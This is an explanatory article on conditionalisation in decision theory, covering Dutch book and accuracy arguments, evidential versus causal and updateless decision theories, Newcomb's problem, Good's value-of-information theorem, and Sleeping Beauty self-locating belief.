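# Conditionalisation in decision theory: self-locating evidence, logical evidence, and the evidential and updateless alternatives

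## Credences, evidence and the decision rules

Conditionalisation is the standard rule in Bayesian epistemology for revising degrees of belief when evidence arrives. Bayesian epistemologists hold that belief comes in degrees and study the norms those degrees should obey. Decision theorists combine degrees of belief with a measure of how much an agent values each outcome to work out what the agent should do. Conditionalisation matters to decision theory because an agent has usually learned something before it chooses, and its choice may depend on whether it includes that information in the calculation.

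### Degrees of belief and how evidence changes them

A possible world is a way things could be, settled in every detail. The actual world is one, and a world just like it except that a particular coin landed tails is another. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) uses "proposition" to mean a set of possible worlds, so the proposition that the coin landed tails is the set of worlds in which it did. This definition doesn't distinguish statements that are true in exactly the same worlds, a limitation Lewis acknowledged and set aside. The equations 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 hold in every possible world, so they count as a single proposition, although a person can be sure of the first and unsure of the second.

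A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most Bayesians require credences to be probabilities, which means that none is negative, the credences in all the separate possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities in which it is true.

One traditional way to show what goes wrong otherwise is a Dutch book. This is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. It will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is false. It then spends $105 on the two bets and collects $100 whether or not A is true.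 The example assumes that an agent with credence 0.75 will pay up to $75 for such a bet, but someone who hates gambling might reasonably refuse.

The conditional probability of H given E compares two credences that the agent holds at the same time:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

The conditional credence P(H | E) is the share of the agent's credence in worlds where E holds that goes to worlds where H holds too. Conditionalisation is the rule that if E is everything the agent learns, its new credence in any H should equal its old P(H | E). The agent sets its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Because the factor is common, an agent who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another remains so.

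Suppose a patient has credence 0.5 that she has a certain disease, and takes a test that is right 99% of the time whether or not the disease is present. Before the result, her credence is 0.495 that she is ill and will test positive, 0.005 that she is ill and will test negative, 0.005 that she is healthy and will test positive, and 0.495 that she is healthy and will test negative. A positive result rules out the two negative cases. Doubling the remaining credences so that they sum to 1 gives her a credence of 0.99 that she is ill. This matches the test's accuracy only because her prior credence was 0.5. If it had been 0.01, the two positive cases would each have had credence 0.0099, and the same result would have raised her credence that she is ill only to 0.5.

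Conditionalisation differs from Bayes' theorem, the formula that people usually apply to such tests. The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability and relates credences held at one time. Conditionalisation, as the handbook entry *Conditionalization* emphasises, is a norm that relates credences held at different times, and one can deny it without making any mistake in arithmetic. The norm also requires the agent to conditionalise on everything that she learns. If the patient learns that her test was positive and, in the same letter, that the laboratory had mixed up its samples, she must conditionalise on both facts.

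An agent can conditionalise on each piece of evidence as it arrives, or it can return to its starting credences and conditionalise them once on its total evidence. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, calls those starting credences "ur-priors". The two procedures give the same result for an agent that never forgets and never miscalculates. If an agent makes a mistake, it carries the error forward when it conditionalises the wrong credence on its next piece of evidence, but not when it returns to its ur-priors.

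So far the possibilities have been whole worlds, but these cannot represent everything a person might know. Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about which world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. A god who found out would learn something without ruling out any world. Philosophers represent this kind of ignorance with centred worlds, each of which is a world together with a time and an individual in it. "The meeting starts at noon" is true at every centre of a world or at none, while "it is now noon" is true at some centres and false at others.

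An agent can spread its credence over centred worlds just as it did over ordinary ones, but conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1, and some self-locating certainties have to be given up as time passes. A professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon has to abandon that certainty half an hour later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), philosophers broadly agree that the rule needs some amendment or supplement for self-locating beliefs, but not on which one.

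### Evidential and causal expected utility

The expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probabilities that must somehow depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why with a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Everyone agrees that the probabilities should reflect this, but there is disagreement about acts that are evidence for a good state of affairs without helping to cause it.

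Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two main theories in a form that isolates the disagreement. Let K range over the ways in which everything outside the agent's causal influence might stand, and let u(K, A) be the utility of performing act A when K holds. In simplified form:

Evidential decision theory (EDT): value of A = Σ P(K | A) × u(K, A)

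Causal decision theory (CDT): value of A = Σ P(K) × u(K, A)

The full version has a second sum inside the first, over the factors that the act does influence, and this inner sum is the same in both theories. The theories differ only in that EDT weights each background state K by its probability given the act, P(K | A), while CDT uses its unconditional probability, P(K).

The two differ in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

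| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the agent should take one box. With these sums of money, one-boxing is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

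Under CDT the contents of the opaque box are part of K, since nothing the agent does now can alter them. If the agent has credence p that the million is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Some concede that an agent who expects to meet the predictor does well to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though the act itself will be irrational. Much of the disagreement is about whether the merits of a disposition also count in favour of the act it produces, and philosophers have not settled it.

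### Supposing an act and learning a fact

Conditional probability has now appeared in two roles, which are easy to confuse because they share a notation. When the patient conditionalises on her test result, she has received evidence and permanently gives up the possibilities it excludes. A follower of EDT computes P(full | one-box) without receiving any evidence. She supposes that she one-boxes, notes the probability, then drops the supposition and does the same for the other act.

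*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses separate variables for the observation and the act. An EDT agent who has observed x picks the act a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a), where V is utility and E is the expectation. A CDT agent maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, sets the act to a and adjusts only what the act causally affects. Evidential and causal decision theorists, in their usual versions, both conditionalise on what they have seen and differ only in how they suppose an act.

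It follows that one can reject EDT and keep conditionalisation. More surprisingly, one can also evaluate acts evidentially without conditionalising on one's observations before choosing. Supposing and learning are linked, in that the thought motivating conditionalisation, according to the handbook entry, is that what we believe on learning E should match what we earlier believed on the supposition of E. But that thought concerns the credences an agent ends up with, and leaves open whether the agent should use those credences to rank its options.

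The ratio formula for conditional probability can't be used to suppose an act that the agent is certain it won't perform. If an agent is certain that it will two-box, it gives one-boxing probability 0, so the formula leaves P(full | one-box) undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that an EDT agent starts with nonzero credence in each of its available acts.

### Policies, and the point from which to judge them

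In the ordinary Newcomb problem the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so conditionalising on observations makes no difference. It does make a difference if both boxes are transparent. In this variant, the predictor puts the million in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw the large box full. The predictor is again 99% accurate.

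The agent can now act differently depending on what it sees. A policy assigns an act to each piece of evidence the agent might receive, for example "leave the $1,000 if the large box is full, take it if the box is empty". With two possible observations and two acts there are four policies, and one can calculate the expected winnings of each from the prior.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected winnings |
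|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

This is evaluation *ex ante*, and the policy in the top row is ex ante optimal. Evaluation *ex interim* comes after the agent has received the evidence but before it acts. An agent that sees a full box compares $1,000,000 for leaving the small box with $1,001,000 for taking both. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, because the agent already has credence 1 that the million is present, and supposing either act cannot change that credence.

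MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call a decision theory updateful if the agent selects an act using probabilities conditional on its observations, and updateless if it selects a whole decision rule, or policy, without conditioning on them. When the agent sees the million, an updateful agent takes both boxes, while an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 because the best policy prescribes that for a full box. The updateless agent uses the observation to determine which part of the policy to carry out, but not to rank policies. Both changes, selecting a policy and not conditioning, are necessary. An agent that compares policies after conditionalising on the full box will favour those that take the $1,000 there, and so will take both boxes as the updateful agent does.

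The choice between updateful and updateless decision theory is independent of the choice between EDT and CDT, and MacDermott and colleagues describe updateless versions of both. What the causal version recommends depends on how early the agent is assumed to plan. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist who plans at any time after being born can no longer affect the prediction, and so will still plan to two-box. Cooper and colleagues therefore judge ex ante optimality evidentially, by what the agent expects conditional on having a given policy.

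With transparent boxes, an agent that conditionalises before choosing has expected winnings of $11,000, while another policy would have given it $990,010. An agent that follows the better policy will probably find the large box full, and must then leave the $1,000 behind even though it knows it would get the million either way. The case raises the question of whether an agent should conditionalise its credences on everything it knows before using them in a decision rule.

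## Why conditionalise: the arguments and what they assume

Conditionalisation is a rule for how an agent should change its credences when it receives evidence, so an argument for it has to show what is wrong with changing them in any other way. The best-known arguments start before the evidence arrives, when the agent can still compare plans for responding to whatever it might learn. They aim to show that the plan to conditionalise is better than any rival, judged by money, accuracy or the results of the agent's actions.

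### Betting before and after the evidence

The bets in a Dutch book can be placed at different times. David Lewis devised one, published by Paul Teller in 1973, in which some bets come before the evidence and another comes after it. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in E and conditional credence 0.6 in H given E, but plans to adopt credence 0.5 in H if it learns E, where conditionalising would give 0.6. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives a general recipe for exploiting such an agent. In this case it works as follows.

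Before anyone knows whether E is true, a bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for $60. The ticket pays $100 if H is true, and the bookmaker will refund the $60 if E turns out to be false. The agent considers this price fair because its credence in H given E is 0.6. The bookmaker also offers a side bet, in which the agent wins $5 if E is true and loses $5 if it is false. The agent considers this fair too, since its credence in E is 0.5. If E turns out to be true, the agent's credence in H becomes 0.5, and the bookmaker buys the ticket back for $50, which the agent now considers fair.

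If E is true, the agent loses $10 on the ticket and wins $5 on the side bet. If E is false, it gets its $60 back and loses $5 on the side bet. Either way it loses $5, which is 5% of the $100 stake. An agent that planned to adopt a credence above 0.6 would lose in the same way if the bets were reversed.

The bookmaker has to know the agent's plan, but otherwise needs no information that the agent lacks. Zendejas Medina (2023) notes in *Just as Planned* that an agent that plans to conditionalise is safe from such schemes. This matters because if bookmakers could exploit every plan, the threat of exploitation would be no reason to prefer one to another.

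Some philosophers accept Dutch book arguments at a single time but distrust those that extend over time. David Christensen compares an agent's beliefs at two times to the beliefs of two people. If one person believes H and another believes not-H, neither is inconsistent. Briggs replies that inference and planning would be impossible if a person's earlier and later beliefs were as independent as those of two strangers. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher object that an agent who foresees the whole sequence of bets will refuse the first ones. Refusing would avoid the loss, but the agent's own credences would still make those bets fair.

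### Reflection and self-doubt

A more serious worry is that almost the same bets support a principle that seems false. Bas van Fraassen proposed this principle, called reflection, in 1984. It requires an agent's current credence in H, on the supposition that its later credence in H will be r, to be r. An agent that obeys reflection treats its future self as an expert, and its present credence equals the average of the credences it might come to have, weighted by how likely each is. The bookmaker can exploit an agent that violates reflection by using the bets described above with "the agent's later credence in H will be r" in place of E.

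Frank Arntzenius devised several cases in which a sensible person would violate reflection. In one, a fair coin toss determines whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by sea, his hosts will replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains when he arrives. He goes by the mountains and, seeing them, is certain of his route. He also knows that his credence in having come that way will fall to 0.5 on arrival, because he would have the same memories after either journey. Reflection requires him to lower his credence to 0.5 now, even though he can see the mountains.

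Another of Arntzenius's cases involves no tampering with memory. A prisoner without a clock knows that his light will go off at midnight if a fair coin landed heads, and will stay on if it landed tails. Shortly before midnight the light is still on. For all he can tell, midnight has already passed, so he has become more confident of tails. At six o'clock he could predict this almost with certainty, yet his credence in tails at that time should be 0.5.

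Sometimes you can calculate how far to trust your future self. Briggs discusses Maher's case of Persi, a magician so eloquent that you will become certain of whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and think he will guess if he doesn't. Reflection requires your credence in heads to be 1 on the supposition that you will become certain of heads. It should instead be 0.95, which is the 0.9 probability that he knows plus half of the remaining 0.1 for a correct guess.

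If a Dutch book can support a false principle, Lewis's Dutch book may not support conditionalisation. Briggs answers by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because there is no possible world in which everything she believes is true. A person who believes that she has contradictory beliefs somewhere is doubting herself, and she may well be right. To tell which problem a Dutch book reveals, Briggs evaluates the same bets in every possible world, including worlds where the agent would have had other credences and rejected the bets. The agent is incoherent if the bets lose in all of these worlds, and merely self-doubting if they lose only in worlds where her credences support making them.

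Briggs argues that by this test an agent who violates conditionalisation is incoherent and one who violates reflection is self-doubting. When the traveller's credence drops from 1 to 0.5 in Shangri-La, he violates conditionalisation, since conditionalising never lowers a credence of 1. On the mountain path, he violates reflection only because he correctly predicts that drop. Briggs also proves that reflection follows from the probability axioms for an introspective agent who is certain that it will conditionalise and that its evidence will be true. The traveller is not certain that he will conditionalise, and neither are you when you are about to talk to Persi.

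This keeps Lewis's argument from being discredited by association, but the traveller remains a problem for conditionalisation itself. On the path he would pay $100 for a ticket that returns $100 if he came by the mountains, and in Shangri-La he would sell it for $50. It is hard to see what he should do differently, and Arntzenius concluded that rational people can violate conditionalisation as well as reflection. Briggs allows that incoherence is sometimes advisable or unavoidable. A sure loss therefore shows that an agent's credences at different times are incoherent, but not always that the agent has made a mistake.

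### Expected accuracy

The risk of losing money to a bookmaker may seem a poor reason for believing anything. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, ask instead whether an agent can expect conditionalisation to have good results for its beliefs. In the version that later authors discuss, the good result is accuracy, or closeness to the truth. Credences are perfectly accurate if they are 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalises each credence by the square of its distance from that ideal value. A credence of 0.6 in H is penalised 0.16 if H is true and 0.36 if H is false.

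The agent in the earlier example has a conditional credence of 0.6 in H given E. If it plans to adopt credence 0.6 on learning E, its expected penalty given E is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it plans to adopt 0.5, the penalty will be 0.25 whether H is true or false. Every credence other than 0.6 has an expected penalty above 0.24, so judged by its own credences, the agent should plan to conditionalise.

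The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that an agent with probabilistic credences expects them to be more accurate than any others. Some scores, such as the plain distance from the truth, lack this property. Under that score, an agent with credence 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 from keeping its credence and only 0.40 from moving to 1, so it would expect to become more accurate by jumping to certainty without any evidence. The argument for conditionalisation assumes that all legitimate measures of accuracy are strictly proper.

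To prove the general result, let U be a plan that assigns a credence function U(E) to each piece of evidence E, and let A(c, w) be the accuracy of credences c in world w. If the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each world, and the agent always learns the true one, then:

expected accuracy of U = Σ P(E) × [ Σ P(w | E) × A(U(E), w) ]

The outer sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence and the inner sum over the worlds in which E is true. The part in brackets is the accuracy that an agent with credences P(· | E) would expect from U(E). By strict propriety, this expected accuracy is greatest when U(E) is P(· | E). The agent can choose U(E) separately for each piece of evidence, so the best plan is to conditionalise on whatever it learns.

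A plan that assigned credence 1 to all truths and 0 to all falsehoods would be perfectly accurate, but an agent following it would have to respond to information it doesn't have. Greaves and Wallace therefore compare only plans that prescribe the same credences in any two worlds where the agent learns the same thing.

Even then, the theorem is about which plan is best in advance. Zendejas Medina points out that the accuracy and Dutch book arguments both also need the premise that a rational agent carries out its best earlier plan once the evidence is in. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends an argument from Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew that avoids planning. In their argument, an agent that has learned E evaluates possible new credences by their accuracy in the worlds where E is true, weighted by its old credence in each of those worlds. The same calculation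 then favours P(· | E). However, someone who doubts conditionalisation may ask why the old weights should still count among those worlds, since preserving their proportions is what the rule requires.

### Planning what to do

The accuracy proof works equally well for actions, with acts in place of credences and utility in place of accuracy. The possible pieces of evidence divide the worlds into groups, or cells, and a policy π assigns an act π(E) to each cell. Let u(a, w) be the utility of act a in world w, where w settles everything except the agent's choice, and assume for simplicity that the choice is no evidence about w. Then:

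expected utility of π = Σ P(E) × [ Σ P(w | E) × u(π(E), w) ]

The part in brackets is the expected utility of the act π(E) under the agent's conditionalised credences. Changing the act in one cell changes only that cell's term, and P(E) multiplies the expected utility of every act in the cell by the same factor. The best policy therefore selects, in each cell, the act with the highest expected utility under P(· | E). An agent that conditionalises and then maximises expected utility does what it would have chosen in advance, so in these circumstances updateful and updateless agents act alike.

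An agent that updates differently will sometimes depart from its best policy. Suppose that after learning E, the agent from the first example can pay $55 for a ticket that returns $100 if H is true. Judged in advance, buying the ticket after learning E is worth $60 − $55 = $5. An agent that moves to credence 0.5 in H will value the ticket at only $50 and refuse to buy it.

The decomposition also explains why people usually want to know more before they choose. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, use the example of a $1 bet at even odds on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose a tipster is as likely to forecast a win as a loss, and that Red Rum's chance of winning is 0.7 if the tipster forecasts a win and 0.2 if he forecasts a loss. The gambler has four policies:

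| If the forecast is a win | If the forecast is a loss | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Bet | −$0.10 |
| Bet | Don't bet | $0.20 |
| Don't bet | Bet | −$0.30 |
| Don't bet | Don't bet | $0 |

A gambler who doesn't hear the forecast has to do the same thing in both cases, so the most she can expect is $0. With the forecast she can expect $0.20, so the information is worth $0.20 to her.

I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. Writing EU(a | E) for the expected utility of act a according to the conditionalised credences, the two values to compare are:

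choosing after learning: Σ P(E) × max EU(a | E)

choosing now: max Σ P(E) × EU(a | E)

In the first line the agent picks the best act separately for each cell E, while in the second it must pick a single act for all of them. The best act for a cell does at least as well in that cell as the best single act does. Summing over the cells, the first value can't be lower than the second, so free information never has negative expected value. It has positive expected value if no single act is best in every cell to which the agent gives positive credence. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state, which will raise at least as much in total as one that must apply the same regime everywhere. The theorem concerns expected value, so a gambler may still lose money by following a bad tip.

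The planning argument and Good's theorem rely on four assumptions about evidence and payoffs:

1. The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, so no two of them are true together and one of them must be true.
2. In each world the agent receives exactly one of these pieces of evidence, and receives it only once.
3. The payoff depends only on the act that the agent takes on the evidence it receives, and not on what its policy prescribes for other evidence.
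4. The probability of receiving each piece of evidence is the same whatever policy the agent has.

An agent that wakes repeatedly with the same evidence violates the second assumption, because it acts on several occasions within a single world. Predictors that react to policies can violate the third and fourth. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's chance of seeing a full box is 99% under some policies and 1% under others, so P(E) depends on the policy and the agent can't ignore it as a constant. Mathematical learning raises a more basic problem, prior to any of these assumptions, because a sum over possible worlds cannot represent uncertainty about facts that hold in all of them.

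Learning can also change what an act is worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines someone choosing between a crime novel, which she would enjoy for its suspense, and a biography. She can read a free plot summary of the novel first. If she does, she will know who the villain is and prefer the biography, so she reasonably declines the summary. One could say that the information isn't free, since it spoils the suspense. That preserves the theorem but makes it apply less often.

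The proof also assumes that an agent should add up the value of each cell without caring how the results are spread. Ahmed and Salow test this with the preferences Maurice Allais described. In a lottery with a hundred tickets, many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. One can arrange the tickets so that the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, which is nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second. Suppose someone with these preferences could find out beforehand whether the winning number is above 11. If it is 11 or below, the two choices become identical, and in at least one of them she will be willing to take an option that she now rejects. If it is above 11, her options pay the same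 and the information is useless. She therefore has reason to avoid learning it in one of the two choices. Expected utility theory forbids this pair of preferences, but some decision theorists consider them rational.

### Not knowing what one has learned

Evidence may fail to form a partition even in ordinary perception. Ahmed and Salow adapt an example from Timothy Williamson, in which someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. She can see where the hand points to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it points at 52, she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These two pieces of evidence overlap, and she can't tell by introspection which of them she has.

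Suppose she can buy a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one at the same price that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she has credence 0.5 in each and should buy neither. If she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three positions she leaves open are even. Conditionalising raises her credence in "even" to two thirds, so she buys the ticket for "even" and loses. The same happens at every other odd position, and at every even position she buys the ticket for "odd" and loses. She loses 60 cents each time she looks, and can predict that she will.

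Nobody could be in this position if people could always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow argue that this assumption about perception is disputed, and that advice as basic as "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on it.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that such cases also affect the accuracy argument. Greaves and Wallace's proof assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition and that the agent is certain that whatever it learns is true. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent is certain it will learn E if and only if E is true. Schoenfield thinks this is too demanding. Someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there while the radio produces only static.

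Let L(E) be the proposition that E is the strongest thing the agent learns. Whatever the agent's evidence is like, exactly one of the propositions L(E) is true, so they do form a partition. When Schoenfield repeats the proof with L(E) in place of E, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalise on L(E) after learning E. In the radio example, learning from the radio that it is raining in Singapore is conclusive evidence that the radio works. The rain itself is no evidence about the radio, so an agent that conditionalises only on the rain leaves its credence that the radio works unchanged.

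When the agent is certain that it will learn E if and only if E is true, conditionalising on E has the same effect as conditionalising on L(E). In the clock case the effects differ, because the observer learns "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53. If she conditionalises on having learned it, she becomes certain that the hand is at exactly 53, buys the right ticket and gains 40 cents each time. But a blurry glance does not seem to justify such a precise belief. More generally, Schoenfield's rule requires agents to be certain of what they have learned, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires this. Matthias Hild found that the Dutch book argument leads to the same rule once one allows evidence of this kind.

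Zendejas Medina accepts these results about plans but rejects the step from the best plan to what the agent should believe. Suppose a poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand. She does have it, but she can't see the other hands, and her evidence suggests that she is behind. She can rationally choose not to raise, because an agent is bound by a plan only when she has learned that its condition holds. Likewise, the observer at the clock has learned that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54, but she hasn't learned that she learned this. She should therefore follow her best plan for the case in which the hand is at one of those positions, which is to conditionalise on this evidence in the ordinary way.

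The reply explains how it could be rational to conditionalise on E even when the plan to do so isn't the most accurate, but the observer will still go on paying 60 cents for losing tickets. Each of her plans is best for its own condition, but the conditions overlap, and following all the plans together is worse than ignoring the clock. Those who defend ordinary conditionalisation in such cases must therefore give up the claim that it always carries out the policy that is best in advance.

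Schoenfield has also suggested conditionalising on L(E) when the evidence is self-locating. Bradley objects, in *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning*, that someone who was certain it was Sunday and now conditionalises on having learned today that it is Monday will still be certain that it is Sunday.

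## Self-locating evidence and the rival update rules

Conditionalisation fails for beliefs whose truth changes with time, like the professor's belief that it is not yet noon. Someone who is certain on Sunday that it is Sunday has credence 0 that it is Monday. If she tries the next morning to conditionalise on its being Monday, P(H | it is Monday) is undefined for every H, so the rule gives her no credences, even about matters unrelated to the day of the week.

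An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by rephrasing her evidence. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, gives the example of Olga, who wakes to find her clock blinking 6 a.m. She knows from the blinking that it reset during the night, but she is certain that it is at most a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again the clock reads 2 p.m. She can't conditionalise on "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", because when she first woke she was certain that this was false. But she can replace "now" with "the second time I wake", which gives her a claim whose truth doesn't change. Her credence that it is now afternoon should equal her earlier credence that it would be afternoon the second time she woke, conditional on the clock reading 2 p.m. then.

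Other self-locating evidence needs no rephrasing. If you don't know at noon what day it is, and learn at 12:05 that it is Monday, the truth value of "today is Monday" has not changed. Ackermans (2024) argues in *Sleeping Beauty* that you can conditionalise on this claim in the ordinary way. Joel Pust objects that you can have a thought about "today" or "now" only at the moment it concerns, so at noon you had no credence in what you learned at 12:05. Ackermans replies that "today" refers to the whole day, so you can have the same thought at both times.

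Olga can rephrase her evidence because she knows which awakening she is having. Philosophers disagree mainly about agents who don't know this.

### Three answers to Sleeping Beauty

Adam Elga introduced the best-known case in 2000, adapting an example by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. On Sunday, experimenters tell Beauty what they are about to do, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. If it landed heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. She cannot tell the awakenings apart. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes, and what it should become if the experimenters then tell her that it is Monday.

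The three main rules all multiply Beauty's Sunday credence P(w) in each world w by some factor, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Let n(w) be the number of awakenings in w at which she has exactly her present evidence, and N(w) the total number of her awakenings in w during the experiment.

| Rule | Factor for world w | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
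| Thirding | n(w) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halving | n(w) / N(w) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halving | 1 if n(w) is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When Beauty wakes, n(w) is 1 for heads and 2 for tails, so thirding gives tails twice the weight of heads. Once she learns that it is Monday, n(w) is 1 for both, but N(w) is still 2 for tails. Lewisian halving therefore gives tails half the weight of heads, so her credence in heads is 2/3.

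Elga argued for 1/3 by noting that the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, since they wake Beauty on Monday either way. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the fair coin is still to be tossed. Heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday must therefore have been equally likely when she woke. Tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday were also equally likely, because nothing in her experience favours one over the other. So her credence in each of the three should have been 1/3. Elga accepted that this violates reflection, because on Sunday Beauty can predict her Monday credence of 1/3 but should not adopt it.

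David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes, because it was 1/2 on Sunday and she learns nothing relevant to the coin by waking. He agreed with Elga that she should conditionalise on "today is Monday", and accepted that her credence in heads would then rise to 2/3. If the toss is on Monday night, this makes her 2/3 confident that an untossed fair coin will land heads. Lewis had to maintain that learning the day gives her evidence about the outcome.

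Double halving avoids this result. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, calls the rule compartmentalised conditionalisation. The agent first discards the centred worlds that her evidence excludes. She then rescales her credences in the worlds that still have at least one centre, and finally divides each world's credence among its remaining centres. Learning that it is Monday removes a centre from the tails world but leaves that world possible, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

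Meacham supports double halving by considering what happens as time passes. When someone watches a reliable clock change from 9:00 to 9:01, she replaces every centred world she thought possible with a later one. If she gives each centred world its own prior, her credences about which world is actual could fluctuate from minute to minute unless a further constraint prevents it. Double halving keeps them constant until she learns something that rules out a world.

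The three rules correspond to principles from anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from their own existence and position. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent reasons as if she were a random member of a "reference class" of observers, or of moments in observers' lives. If this class contains all of Beauty's awakenings in the experiment, the chance of picking one with her present evidence is n(w)/N(w), the factor for Lewisian halving. If the class is minimal, containing only awakenings with exactly her present evidence, then in any world that has such awakenings the chance is 1, which gives double halving. The self-indication assumption weights worlds in proportion to the number of observers they contain. Adding it to self-sampling multiplies n(w)/N(w) by N(w), leaving n(w), which is the factor for thirding.

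The self-sampling assumption's results depend heavily on the choice of reference class. If the class also included a billion awakenings of other people, N(w) would be almost the same for heads and tails, and Beauty's credence in heads would be very close to 1/3.

### The relevance-limiting thesis

Suppose you are alone at home with the phone unplugged, watching a film you know by heart. You learn only that time is passing, and it seems that your beliefs about what the world is like should stay the same. Titelbaum generalises this intuition as the relevance-limiting thesis: an agent who learns only self-locating information should never change a credence that is not self-locating.

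People often defend halving by appealing to something like this thesis, since Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up in just these circumstances. But Lewisian halving violates the thesis, because Beauty raises her credence in heads when she hears that it is Monday, even though she learns only where she is in time. Of the three rules, only double halving obeys the thesis.

Titelbaum argues against the thesis by comparing Beauty's credence in heads at three times. She knows the day both on Sunday night and late on Monday, after the experimenters have told her, so she can replace "today" with the name of the day, much as Olga replaced "now". This shows that she has learned nothing about the coin in between, so her credence in heads should be the same at both times. Between waking on Monday and hearing what day it is, no claim about "today" changes its truth value, so she can conditionalise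 on "today is Monday" in the ordinary way. This eliminates tails-and-Tuesday and raises her credence in heads. If it rises to its Sunday value, it must have been lower when she woke.

The argument makes no assumption about how likely Monday and Tuesday are if the coin landed tails, so it shows only that Beauty's waking credence in heads is below 1/2, not that it is 1/3.

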